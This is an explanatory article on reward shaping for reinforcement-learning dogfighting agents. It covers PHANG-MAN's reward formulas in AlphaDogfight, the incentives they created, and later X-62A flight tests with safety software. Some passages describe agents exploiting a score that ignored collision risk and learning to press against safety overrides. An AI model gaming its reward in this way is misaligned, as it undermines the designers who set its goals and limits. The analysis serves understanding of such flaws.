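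Another way to control risk is to change what the agent maximises. Suppose one policy wins 60 per cent of its fights and loses 40 per cent, while another wins 25 per cent, draws 70 per cent and loses 5 per cent. With 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, both average 0.2, so an agent that maximises average return would not favour either. A risk-sensitive learner might instead maximise its average return over the worst tenth of its fights, and would choose the second policy, which scores −0.5 on that measure against −1 for the first. Raising the penalty for a loss to 2 would also favour the second policy, which would then average 0.15 against −0.2 for the first. The learning algorithms used by Selmonaj and colleagues, by Källström and Heintz, and by Jung and colleagues all maximise average return, so their designers had to build any caution into the rewards.

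## The AlphaDogfight agent built from shaped rewards

Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent, PHANG-MAN (Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers), finished second of eight. It is unusual because its designers published nearly everything about its rewards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for each reward term, the training settings and the test results of 13 versions of the agent, so readers can calculate the reward the agent could get from a manoeuvre and compare that with how it fought.

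PHANG-MAN has two layers. The lower layer has three policies, each able to fly a whole fight, and the upper layer is a policy selector that chooses which one is active. The active policy sets the controls 50 times a second. The team trained all four networks with soft actor-critic, giving each its own reward.

### The terms

Most of the terms take effect around some threshold, such as a minimum distance. The team made these changes gradual with the logistic function

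$$S(x;\,k,\,x_0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}},$$

which is close to 0 when $x$ is well below $x_0$ and close to 1 when it is well above. A larger $k$ makes the change more abrupt.

The relative-position term is for getting behind the opponent and pointing at it. Let $\bar\theta$ and $\bar\phi$ be the track angle and the adverse angle divided by 180, and let $A = S(\bar\phi;\,18,\,0.5)$. $A$ is near 0 when the agent is behind its opponent, near 1 when it is in front, and changes mostly between 68 and 112 degrees. The term is then

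$$r_{\text{position}} = (1-\bar\theta) - (2-\bar\theta)\,A.$$

When the agent is directly behind the opponent, this reward is $1-\bar\theta$, which is 1 if the agent points at the opponent and 0 if it points away. When the agent is in front of the opponent, the reward is −1 whichever way the agent points. An agent that is nose to nose with its opponent and able to fire therefore receives the same −1 as an agent with the opponent on its tail.

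The closure term is for catching up from behind. If $v$ is the speed of approach in feet per second and $d$ the distance in feet, it is

$$r_{\text{closure}} = \frac{v}{500}\,(1-A)\;S\!\left(d;\,\tfrac{1}{500},\,2900\right).$$

An agent that closes at 250 ft per second earns 0.49 per step at 5,000 ft but only 0.01 at 1,000 ft, where more speed would carry it past its target. A full approach from 5,000 to 1,000 ft earns about 210 before discounting, however fast the agent flies it. In this respect the closure term resembles potential-based shaping. But the agent loses none of this reward if it overshoots and then pulls away in front of the opponent, so it could in principle collect the reward repeatedly. The relative-position term discourages this by subtracting 1 for every step the agent spends in front. Pope and colleagues say the closure term also penalizes the agent for letting the opponent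 close in from behind, but the formula they print is zero in that situation.

The team calls it a gun snap when one aircraft has the other in its gun zone. The agent receives a reward $\beta_B$ at every step in which its nose points within 1 degree of the opponent from roughly 1,000 to 2,900 ft away. It receives a penalty $\beta_R$ when the opponent's nose points within about 2 degrees of the agent from roughly 400 to 4,100 ft away. The sizes of $\beta_B$ and $\beta_R$ differ between policies.

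The simulated gun works from 500 to 3,000 ft and within 1 degree of the nose. The penalty covers a larger region than this, and the reward covers a smaller one. The larger penalty region makes sense because an agent that waits until it is losing health reacts too late. The reward leaves out distances from 500 to 1,000 ft, where the gun does the most damage.

Two terms keep the aircraft away from limits. The hard-deck term is

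$$r_{\text{deck}} = -4\left[1 - S\!\left(h;\,\tfrac{1}{20},\,1300\right)\right],$$

where $h$ is the height in feet. It is almost zero at 1,400 ft, −2 at 1,300 ft and almost −4 at 1,200 ft, so the agent gets a warning before it reaches the fatal 1,000 ft. The too-close term is a penalty of up to 2 for flying within 800 ft of the opponent from behind, to discourage overshooting.

Two of the printed formulas contradict the team's descriptions. The penalty for an enemy gun snap has an extra minus sign, which makes it a reward, and the too-close penalty applies beyond 800 ft instead of within it. Both are probably misprints. An agent trained on the first formula would have tried to get shot at, which PHANG-MAN did not do.

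None of these terms is potential-based, although Pope and colleagues cite the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The agent collects the position and gun-snap rewards at every step while it stays where it is.

### Three policies from different sums

The control-zone policy is named after a region behind the defender where an attacker can answer anything the defender does and keep its advantage. The region is roughly a cone from the defender's tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 ft and 40 degrees at 4,000 ft. The policy's reward is the sum of all six terms, with gun snaps worth 3 in either direction. Retired fighter pilots helped the team design this reward.

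The aggressive and conservative shooters have a simpler reward:

$$r_{\text{shooter}} = -\bar\theta^{\,4/9} + r_{\text{gun, for}} + r_{\text{gun, against}} + r_{\text{deck}}.$$

A penalty on the track angle replaces the terms for position, closure and excessive closeness. Its exponent of 4/9 makes the last few degrees count for more. If the penalty were proportional to the angle, turning from 10 degrees off target to 1 degree would raise the agent's reward by 0.05. With the exponent, the same turn raises it by 0.18, so the agent has a stronger incentive to finish lining up its shot.

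The shooters differ in how the gun-snap reward depends on distance. For the conservative shooter it is 3 at any distance within the rewarded range. For the aggressive shooter it is

$$\beta_B(d) = 2\left(1 + \frac{2900-d}{1900}\right),$$

which falls from 4 at 1,000 ft to 2 at 2,900 ft. Its penalty for enemy gun snaps similarly falls from 4 at 400 ft to 2 at 4,100 ft.

The formulas give the following rewards per step at a distance of 1,500 ft, far above the hard deck and leaving out the closure term:

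| Position | Control zone | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, nose on it | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Beside the opponent, nose on it | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Nose to nose | −1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tail to tail | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Opponent behind, nose on the agent | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.4 |

The control-zone policy gets the most reward from behind its opponent and has a reason to avoid meeting it head-on. The shooters get as much reward from the side as from behind, and they lose nothing in a head-on exchange at this distance. Pope and colleagues report behaviour that fits these numbers. The control-zone policy manoeuvres for the opponent's tail, while the shooters attack from every direction, including head-on.

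The aggressive and conservative shooters both lose about as much reward from an enemy gun snap as they gain from one of their own, so they break even at similar odds. They differ in the distance they prefer. The aggressive shooter moves in close for shots that do more damage, which exposes it to counter-attack. The conservative shooter tries to keep the opponent in its sights, even from so far away that it does little damage. In defence, the conservative shooter evades distant fire as hard as close fire, and the team calls it the more aggressive evader of the two.

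### Choosing a policy ten times a second

The selector chooses again after every five actions of the low-level policy. It outputs one number for each policy and activates the policy with the highest number. The team froze the low-level policies before training the selector so that their behaviour would not change while it learned what each one does. They could also add another policy later to fill a gap in the agent's skills.

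The selector's reward is

$$r_{\text{selector}} = -\bar\theta + r_{\text{gun, for}} + r_{\text{gun, against}} + r_{\text{deck}},$$

with gun snaps worth 5 in either direction. The track-angle penalty never exceeds 1, so the gun-snap terms dominate whenever either aircraft can fire. The team included the penalty because gun snaps alone are sparse. They kept the hard-deck term because switching between policies could take the aircraft too low even though each policy had separately learned to stay high enough.

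The team wanted this reward to follow the score. It applies under conditions similar to those in the simulator's damage formula, but its size doesn't change with the damage rate. Between 1,000 and 2,900 ft, damage falls from 0.8 to 0.04 per second, while the selector's reward stays at 5.

The selector used a different mix of policies against an aircraft that moved at random than against a copy of itself. In one recorded fight, it started with an advantage, closed in, overshot once after about 10 seconds, then held its aim from about 22 to 26 seconds and won. Pope and colleagues report that the selector's win rate against any opponent was at least as high as the best single policy's, and often much higher.

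A selector can only choose among behaviours the low-level policies have learned, so if flawed rewards make all three avoid a useful manoeuvre, no reward for the selector will fully restore it. Lockheed Martin still favoured separate policies years later. In Aviation Week's *Skunk Works Boss Details AI Approach For Air Combat*, John Clark, who ran the company's experimental aircraft division, argued that a single algorithm for every task would suffer from "behavioral crosstalk" between competing aims.

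### Training, playbacks and revisions

A low-level policy took up to a month to reach its best performance, and a selector took up to a week. One machine with 64 processor cores and eight graphics processors could run 21 simulations at a time, and the flight model was the bottleneck. The team gave this slow training as a reason for shaping the rewards, since the agent had to learn as much as possible from every simulated fight.

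The PHANG-MAN team combined shaping with a curriculum. An agent first fought easy scripted opponents until it won more often than it lost. The team then added harder ones, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, single low-level policies and imitations of other teams' agents. The pool eventually held 30 opponents besides the agent itself, and the program more often chose those the agent had trouble beating. Because the team used shaping and the curriculum together, the method cannot show how much of PHANG-MAN's skill came from its rewards and how much from its opponents.

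The team also got around sparse rewards by training both shooters only from positions in which one aircraft already had the other in its gun zone. Fights that begin like this end quickly, so the team gave both aircraft ten times their normal health. This added many more moments of shooting and being shot at to the stored experience from which the policies learned, but it also changed what the rewards encouraged.

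A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks of a few fights to judge how each low-level policy flew, and the team revised the reward formulas several times until the policies behaved as intended. The team also tested agents in 25 fights against each of five opponents and used the results to decide what to change next. The team could also spot a missing skill from the results against individual opponents. For example, if one opponent often drove the agent into the hard deck, the team looked for a low-level policy that was better at low altitude.

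Pope and colleagues show one of these revisions by listing two generations of the control-zone policy. The second generation added the too-close penalty and set the controls 50 times a second instead of ten. The paper does not record what the experts saw in the playbacks or which complaint led to which change, so others can copy the final formulas but not the judgement behind them. Playbacks can reveal visible faults such as overshooting, but they are less suited to showing that an agent would earn more reward by winning slowly, because a long pursuit with steady aim looks like good flying.

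The team also found that the same network could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose it on another. Its outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because of rounding, and the difference grew as the network made 50 decisions a second. They fixed this by truncating the decimals of the network's inputs and outputs. If such a small difference can reverse a result, testing a reward requires many fights.

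### Why a slower kill can earn more

The shooters receive a reward for each step of aiming but none for the kill, which ends the fight and with it the aiming reward. This is a milder form of the problem seen in the pursuer that never shoots. Pope and colleagues do not calculate the effect, but it can be calculated from their formulas.

Suppose that the opponent has its full health of 1, that the agent keeps perfect aim from a constant distance, and that the opponent never gets to shoot back. At 1,500 ft the gun does 0.6 damage per second, so a kill takes 1.67 seconds, or about 83 steps. At 2,500 ft it does 0.2 per second, and a kill takes 5 seconds, or 250 steps. If each step earns $\beta$, the discounted total over $n$ steps is

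$$\beta\,\frac{1-0.99^n}{1-0.99} = 100\,\beta\,(1-0.99^n).$$

For the conservative shooter, $\beta$ is 3 at both 1,500 ft and 2,500 ft. For the aggressive shooter, it is 3.47 at 1,500 ft and 2.42 at 2,500 ft. If the target has ten times the health, a kill takes about 833 steps at 1,500 ft and about 2,500 steps at 2,500 ft.

| Policy and health | Kill from 1,500 ft | Kill from 2,500 ft |
|---|---|---|
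| Conservative, normal health | 170 | 276 |
| Aggressive, normal health | 197 | 222 |
| Conservative, tenfold health | 300 | 300 |
| Aggressive, tenfold health | 347 | 242 |

With normal health, both shooters earn more from the slower kill, because the gun does three times as much damage at 1,500 ft as at 2,500 ft, while even the aggressive reward is only 1.4 times as large.

Multiplying health by ten removes the advantage of a slow kill. Both kills then come so late that discounting makes the end of the fight almost irrelevant, and only the reward per step matters. The conservative shooter has no preference between the two distances, and the aggressive one prefers the closer. This matches the behaviour the team intended and reported. But it also means the shooters trained in fights where killing the opponent barely changed their return, while a fight in the competition could end in two seconds.

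Most of the assumptions match the team's own account. In their earlier paper, Pope and colleagues confirm that full health is 1 and that they gave no reward for reducing the opponent's health to zero. Their published settings include the discount factor and the size of the gun-snap rewards. Constant distance is a simplification that is reasonable for an agent that trails its opponent but not for a head-on pass, in which the aircraft cross the whole gun zone in a few seconds. The calculation also leaves out the small track-angle penalty and the entropy bonus.

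The calculation also assumes perfect aim, but relaxing that assumption does not reverse the result. If the conservative shooter had a 1 per cent chance at each step of permanently losing its aim, the totals with normal health would be 122 and 150. A real opponent that escapes may also come back and win, which would give the agent a better reason to hurry.

The same calculation applies to the selector. Pope and colleagues mention tenfold health only for the shooters, so the selector may have trained with normal health. It makes ten decisions a second, and a kill takes 17 decisions at 1,500 ft and 50 at 2,500 ft. If it receives 5 for each decision, the totals are 77 and 197. With tenfold health, they would be 406 and 497. At either health level, the selector would earn more by activating whichever policy keeps the opponent under fire from further away.

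A large enough reward for the kill itself could have corrected this. With a bonus $K$, the conservative shooter's total is $300\,(1-0.99^n) + K \times 0.99^n$, so a quick kill is better only if $K$ exceeds 300, the value of shooting forever. With tenfold health, even a bonus of 300 would be worth less than 0.1 at the start of an attack from 1,500 ft. It would be simpler to make the gun-snap reward proportional to the damage done. If destroying an undamaged aircraft earned 100 in total, the kill from 1,500 ft would be worth 68 after discounting and the one from 2,500 ft would be worth 37.

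### Breaking off at 800 feet

PHANG-MAN's fights in the AlphaDogfight final suggest that these incentives mattered. According to Pope and colleagues, their agent scored 7 per cent more gun snaps than Heron Systems' agent, but from further away, so each did less damage on average. It also seemed to stop attacking inside 800 ft to get into a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept coming head-on. PHANG-MAN usually lost in the first exchange, often with its opponent almost out of health. When it survived that exchange, it generally gained the better position.

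Pope and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to value future position over immediate damage because it trained with tenfold health. With normal health, the fight often ended before another exchange. They also note that the agent could not observe its opponent's health and received no reward that depended on it, and they conclude that they inadvertently trained it to give away near victories. According to the input list in their supplement, neither the selector nor the low-level policies received either aircraft's health. With this information, an agent could have learned to take one more second of risk against a nearly defeated opponent.

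A more direct cause, which the team does not mention, may lie in the reward formulas. The agent's gun-snap reward fades out as it gets closer than 1,000 ft. At 800 ft only 2 per cent of the reward is left, but the penalty for an enemy gun snap still applies in full. A conservative shooter that is nose to nose with its opponent therefore receives about 0 per step at 1,500 ft but about −2.9 at 800 ft. At 800 ft the aggressive shooter receives about −3.7 and the control-zone policy about −3.9, while the selector's own reward falls to −4.9. But in the simulator, both aircraft lose health at the same rate of 0.88 per second.

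All four networks therefore had an incentive to break off at about the distance where PHANG-MAN did. Designers may have good reason to use such a formula, since a real pilot who presses a head-on attack to 500 ft risks a collision. But the competition scored damage, and the simulated gun did the most damage at exactly this range.

The explanations are compatible, and no experiment separates them. Such an experiment would have to retrain the shooters with normal health and, separately, with a gun-snap reward that extends down to 500 ft. Some of the difference may not come from rewards at all. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credited many of its wins over Lockheed Martin to steadier aim. His agent set its controls about ten times a second, and he said it did damage in the fractions of a second when its opponent's nose drifted off target.

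### Thirteen versions compared

The team trained 13 versions of the complete agent and tested each in 100 fights against each of three opponents: the first version of PHANG-MAN, the conservative shooter alone and the aggressive shooter alone. The 100 fights used 50 starting situations, each flown from both sides, split almost evenly between offensive, defensive and neutral. The team ranked the versions by total wins minus total losses. The first version scored 52. Version 9b had the highest score, 134, and the team entered it in the final.

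Version 10 is the most interesting for the question of shaping because its selector received rewards and penalties only for gun snaps. The selectors of the other versions in this table also had the track-angle and hard-deck terms. The wins, losses and draws are totals over all 300 fights.

| Version | Selector's reward | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Gun snaps, track angle, deck | 181 | 70 | 49 | 111 |
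| 9b | Gun snaps, track angle, deck | 191 | 57 | 52 | 134 |
| 10 | Gun snaps only | 150 | 59 | 91 | 91 |
| 11a | Gun snaps, track angle, deck | 179 | 60 | 61 | 119 |
| 11b | Gun snaps, track angle, deck | 184 | 58 | 58 | 126 |

Version 10 did worst of the five because it won less and drew more, above all against the conservative shooter, which it beat only 38 times, compared with 59 to 62 times for the others. It lost about as many fights as 9b, 11a and 11b, and fewer than version 7. This pattern would be expected if the track-angle term helps an agent to start attacks, because without it the selector gets no immediate reward for turning towards an opponent when neither aircraft can fire.

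The comparison is only suggestive, because the versions differ in other ways too. Versions 11a and 11b trained more on starting positions like those in the competition, which resemble the ones in the test. Version 7 is the closest match to version 10. It has the same mix of starting positions and the same kinds of low-level policy, but its control-zone policy had trained for three weeks instead of four. Pope and colleagues give selector training times for only some versions: five days for 9a, six for 9b, three for 11a and four for 11b.

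A 20-point difference, like the one between versions 7 and 10, can also easily arise without a change in the reward. Version 9a had one day less training than 9b and scored 116, which is 18 points lower. Version 8 differs from version 7 only in cutting off decimals in the selector, and it scored 13 points less. Two equally good versions would typically differ by around 20 points by chance over 300 fights each. Version 9b's score of 134 probably also overstates its ability a little, because the team picked it for having the highest of 13 totals.

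Version 10 had 91 draws and the four versions compared with it had between 49 and 61, a difference that is harder to attribute to luck in the test fights. But version 3 also had 91 draws, even though its selector was rewarded for good position, based on the adverse angle. Version 3 differed from neighbouring versions in which low-level policies it used and in how its network processed past states, so other design choices can change the number of draws as much as the missing track-angle term might have.

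Version 10 also doesn't show how an agent performs without shaping. Its low-level policies had trained on the full set of reward terms for weeks and could already fly, pursue and shoot. Its selector only had to learn when to use each policy, and it was rewarded for every step of aiming rather than for the result of the fight. A selector may be able to learn from a sparser reward than an untrained agent, which has to learn everything, including how to use the controls.

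The hard-deck term made no visible difference at this level. Version 10, whose selector had no such term, lost three of its 300 fights by flying too low. Version 11b had the term and also lost three that way, while 9b and 11a lost none. The low-level policies' own deck penalties were probably enough.

The three test opponents were also closely related to the agents they tested. The team chose them because they resembled earlier versions of other teams' agents, but two of them were the same shooters that most of the tested agents used as low-level policies. None of the three had trained on a reward for pressing a head-on attack inside 1,000 ft, so the test could show little about how PHANG-MAN would cope with an opponent that had.

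## Contests with pilots and flights in real aircraft

In the AlphaDogfight final of August 2020, PHANG-MAN met an opponent that did press head-on attacks to very close range. According to DeMay and colleagues, the eight teams' agents fought only the Johns Hopkins laboratory's own agents in the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020. The laboratory's agents ranged from one that flew straight and level to one that had learned by self-play. In May 2020 the teams' agents fought each other in a practice round. The finals took three days. The teams' agents fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and each other on the second. On the third day the top four played knockout matches, and the champion then fought a human pilot.

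| Match | Kills |
|---|---|
| Semi-final: Heron Systems against Aurora | 17 to 2 |
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI | 13 to 2 |
| Final: Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin | 16 to 4 |
| Heron Systems against the pilot | 5 to 0 |

The result of the final is unlikely to be due to luck. If the two agents had been equally good, Heron's would have won 16 or more of 20 fights less than 1 per cent of the time.

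The pilot, call sign Banger, had graduated from the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset, and the laboratory had designed its display to give a pilot the same information as the agent. The five fights began from neutral positions at different altitudes. Heron's agent won all five, usually at the merge, the moment when two approaching aircraft pass each other. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight.

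Five fights are too few to measure an agent's skill precisely, since an agent with only a 55 per cent chance of beating this pilot in each fight would still win all five one time in 20. Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. The two agents had the same perfect record against such pilots but finished 16–4 against each other, so a win over a pilot is weak evidence of which team had the better reward.

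### Why head-on attacks paid

The damage formula explains much of the appeal of a head-on attack. Suppose that two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of $v$ feet per second, and that one of them keeps perfect aim from 3,000 ft down to 500 ft. The other loses

$$\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000-d}{2500}\cdot\frac{1}{v}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{1250}{v}$$

of its health. If each aircraft flies at 600 ft per second, about 410 miles per hour, this comes to 1.04, so a single pass of about two seconds is enough for a kill. An attacker that breaks off at 800 ft does only 0.81 and leaves its opponent alive with 19 per cent of its health. PHANG-MAN tended to break off at about that distance.

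The official score also favours head-on attacks because it is higher for faster kills. A kill after 10 seconds scores 0.97 and a kill after two minutes scores 0.6. If a failed attack scores zero, an agent that maximises the score should prefer a 65 per cent chance of a head-on kill after 10 seconds to a certain kill after two minutes. Speed doesn't matter in a match that counts only kills, but a head-on exchange still favours the agent that aims better. The simulator also doesn't penalise near misses.

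Pilots' training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the aircraft could collide. A pilot who has always practised under these rules will have little experience of making such attacks or defending against them. DeMay and colleagues note that Banger used tactics much like standard F-16 manoeuvres. The match therefore put an agent trained for the simulator's rules against a pilot trained for different ones. The aim of the competition was to win by the simulator's rules, so the attacks weren't reward hacking in the strict sense. But they exploited a score that left out the risk of collision, which every air force cares about.

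### What the result says about Heron's reward

DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success largely to its aggressive and highly accurate gun attacks from the front, but they do not give the reward its agent was trained with. Heron may have used a shaping term for aiming that still gave reward at 500 ft, where Lockheed Martin's had faded out. Its agent may equally have learned the tactic from rewards for damage or wins, because the rules alone made it worthwhile. The two agents also differed in ways other than their rewards, such as how often they set their controls. The 16–4 result is therefore no evidence that Heron shaped its reward better than Lockheed Martin, or shaped it at all.

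The tactic also relied on the simulator's perfect information. At 2,000 ft the edge of the simulated gun zone is 35 ft from its centre, so an error of that size in the opponent's position could cause a miss.

The simulated gun also hits instantly, while real bullets take roughly half a second to cover 2,000 ft. A target crossing in front of the shooter at 600 ft per second moves 300 ft in that time, so a pilot has to aim well ahead of it. A track-angle reward that peaks when the nose points straight at the opponent would train an agent with a real gun to shoot behind a crossing target. In a head-on pass the target hardly moves sideways, so the simplification matters less.

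### From the simulator to an F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then put learned agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew it in the first flights in December 2022. DARPA said the opponents and weapons in these flights were simulated. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of AlphaDogfight, in 2021, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

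The X-62A made 21 test flights before its first fight with another aircraft. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed over 100,000 lines of code. In September 2023 the aircraft flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air. The agents first defended, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose engagements in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which was probably their combined speed.

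Because of this distance, the flights provide only limited evidence about Heron's winning tactic. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, a head-on attack that ends at 2,000 ft does only 16 per cent of the damage of a full pass. An agent that keeps such a distance has to win another way, usually by getting behind its opponent.

Officials withheld the agents' win-loss record for national security reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said that asking who won would miss much of the tests' purpose. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said only that the agents "performed well in general". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Hefron said that the agents had consistently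 beaten human pilots in simulation.

Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements. He did not specify the opponents, the rules or the number of fights, and he had a commercial interest in the product.

In May 2024 the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while it pursued a crewed jet, as Copp reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024). The flight demonstrated the Air Force's confidence in the aircraft's safety but did not measure how well the agent fights.

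### Keeping a learned agent within the rules

Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the simulations in which the agents learned to win lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane". An agent rewarded for winning but not penalised for overloading the wings has no incentive to avoid doing so. The team added structural limits before the live flights. Designers can build such a limit into the reward, treat it as a constraint on training, or enforce it with separate software, and the choice affects how reliably the agent stays within it.

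If the reward includes a penalty for unsafe flying, the agent trades safety against winning. Suppose a kill adds 1 to the reward and passing within 500 ft of the opponent subtracts 0.3. The agent will then pass that close whenever doing so raises its chance of a kill by more than 30 percentage points. Designers can raise the penalty, but a very large one may teach an untrained agent to avoid its opponent altogether, as heavy penalties for losing can.

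With a constraint, designers specify how often the agent may break a rule, for example once in 1,000 fights. The learning algorithm raises the penalty when violations exceed that rate and lowers it when they fall below it, so designers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance. Soft actor-critic adjusts its temperature in a similar way to maintain entropy. However, the limit holds only on average and only in fights like those in training.

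Separate software checks the agent's commands and overrides any that would break a limit, whatever the agent has learned. This is the most dependable way to enforce limits that engineers can state exactly. However, if the software was absent in training, an override can put the agent in situations it has never practised. If the software was present but the reward did not penalise overrides, the agent can learn to constantly push against the limits and rely on the software to stop it.

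Public descriptions of the X-62A mostly concern software separate from the agents. The War Zone describes "safety trips", code that defines the permitted range of flight, helps avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and restricts the use of weapons. The agents send their commands to a separate area of the flight controls, which Lockheed Martin engineer Que Harris called a "sandbox". Safety pilots could also disengage the agent independently, but Edwards Air Force Base reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The Test Pilot School continued this work in April 2026 in a programme called Have Holidays. It tested improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

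The 2023 campaign ended without any violations of the training rules. This is good evidence that the whole system flew safely, but weaker evidence that the agents had learned to fly safely, because the officials did not disclose how often the safety software intervened. The number of flights was also small. Hefron said that pilots never had to take over in the 21 flights before the dogfights, but a system that needed a takeover in 13 per cent of flights would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 21 without one.

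Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a procedure for certifying machine-learned agents for flight-critical systems. The two obstacles he named were understanding what an agent does and verifying it. Publishing the reward would help with understanding, because engineers could calculate which behaviour it favours, as they can for PHANG-MAN. They would still have to verify the policy, because training may not produce the best policy for that reward.

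### Why successful flights say little about shaping

The flights do not show which reward terms helped, because the teams have not published most of their rewards and none of these tests compared agents that differed only in reward. Hefron said that the agents taught themselves through billions of simulations, and Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that they were "rewarded" for doing the right thing. That description could apply to either a sparse reward for winning or a sum of ten shaping terms.

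The frequent software changes also make it hard to tell how the reward affected the agent's flying. If an agent improved between flights, the cause could have been new training, a correction to the flight controls or a different safety limit. Aerospace America reports that engineers often made the changes overnight and loaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. This made sense for a team that wanted a working aircraft quickly, but isolating the effect of the reward would have required holding everything else fixed.

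Flights also cannot measure the main benefit of shaping, which is faster learning, because the policy learns in simulation and the reward has no further role once the policy is fixed. A flight can show whether the behaviour that the reward produced carries over to a real aircraft.

### Evading missiles: Have Remy

The Have Remy project tested this directly in 2025. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, to train agents to dodge missiles. The participants explain in Aerospace America that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew in the X-62A that autumn.

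This random variation is called domain randomisation. No simulator matches a real aircraft exactly, so designers vary the simulated physics from one episode to the next. An agent that copes with the whole range should also cope with the real aircraft, provided that the aircraft's physics fall within that range. The reward formula can stay the same, but the agent maximises its average reward over many slightly different aircraft, so it is less likely to learn a manoeuvre that earns a high reward only if the simulator is exactly right.

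After takeoff, the crew began each test by choosing an agent and a scenario on a tablet and handing over control. The agent then reacted to a simulated missile until it dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, and the crew took back control. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 of these trials, or test points, across the half-dozen flights.

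Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but some were not. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled how an agent began a left turn. A pilot would normally bank left and pull, but the agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and then dived.

A reward that counted only survival could produce this manoeuvre, because it would not favour a turn that the crew could tolerate. The manoeuvre may instead have been the better way to dodge that missile. The participants did not publish the reward, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. A designer could add a penalty for negative g to protect a crew, but in an uncrewed aircraft the same penalty would rule out a useful manoeuvre for no benefit.

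A Lockheed Martin executive told reporters that the aircraft had responded in a way that would keep the pilot alive, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). The participants were more cautious, saying that evasion was impossible in some scenarios and that the project was meant to test whether skills from simulation would carry over to flight. They all agreed that the skills did carry over. If behaviour carries over this faithfully, so will any bad habits learned from a flawed reward, which makes it more worthwhile to look for them in simulation first.

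Have Remy also suggests that slow training is becoming a weaker reason for shaping. PHANG-MAN's team shaped its rewards partly because training was very slow, but Lockheed Martin says that Have Remy's agents trained in hours on billions of simulated missions. With so many missions, even rare successes give an agent plenty to learn from. However, missile evasion is short and gives a clear result every time, so success at it would not show that an agent could learn a five-minute dogfight without shaping.

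The project had nearly everything needed for a proper comparison: dozens of agents, a common set of scenarios and a simulator that could reproduce what happened in flight. It could have flown two agents with the same network and training, one without a particular reward term, in the same scenarios on the same day.

### Intercepts with a real sensor: Have Heat

In April 2026 the X-62A flew with a real sensor in a programme called Have Heat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights against a T-38, a jet trainer. An infrared pod tracked the T-38 by its heat and passed the data to the agent, which flew the X-62A into position for an attack. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin disclosed the flights on 4 August, according to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

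These flights partly answer the objection about perfect information. Earlier X-62A tests typically used simulated target data, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, while real sensor data are noisy and incomplete. An intercept is still easier than a dogfight, because the agent only has to reach a position, not keep its aim on an opponent that is trying to kill it. Lockheed Martin gives the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

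A shaping term can be accurate even when the sensors are noisy. The simulator records the target's exact position, so designers can calculate the reward from that while the policy learns to act on only what the sensor would detect. The policy doesn't need the reward in flight, so it doesn't need the exact angle to the target either.

### From one test aircraft to a fleet

In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft belongs to VENOM, a programme that converts ordinary F-16s into test aircraft without changing their core software. The pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. The announcement describes the aircraft and its equipment but includes no combat results.

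More test aircraft could make controlled comparisons of rewards easier. The X-62A is the only one of its kind, so flying an agent trained with a deliberately worse reward would take time away from other projects. With several similar aircraft, a team could fly two versions of an agent in the same week. DARPA plans to use the fleet to test multiple agents but has not said that it will compare rewards.

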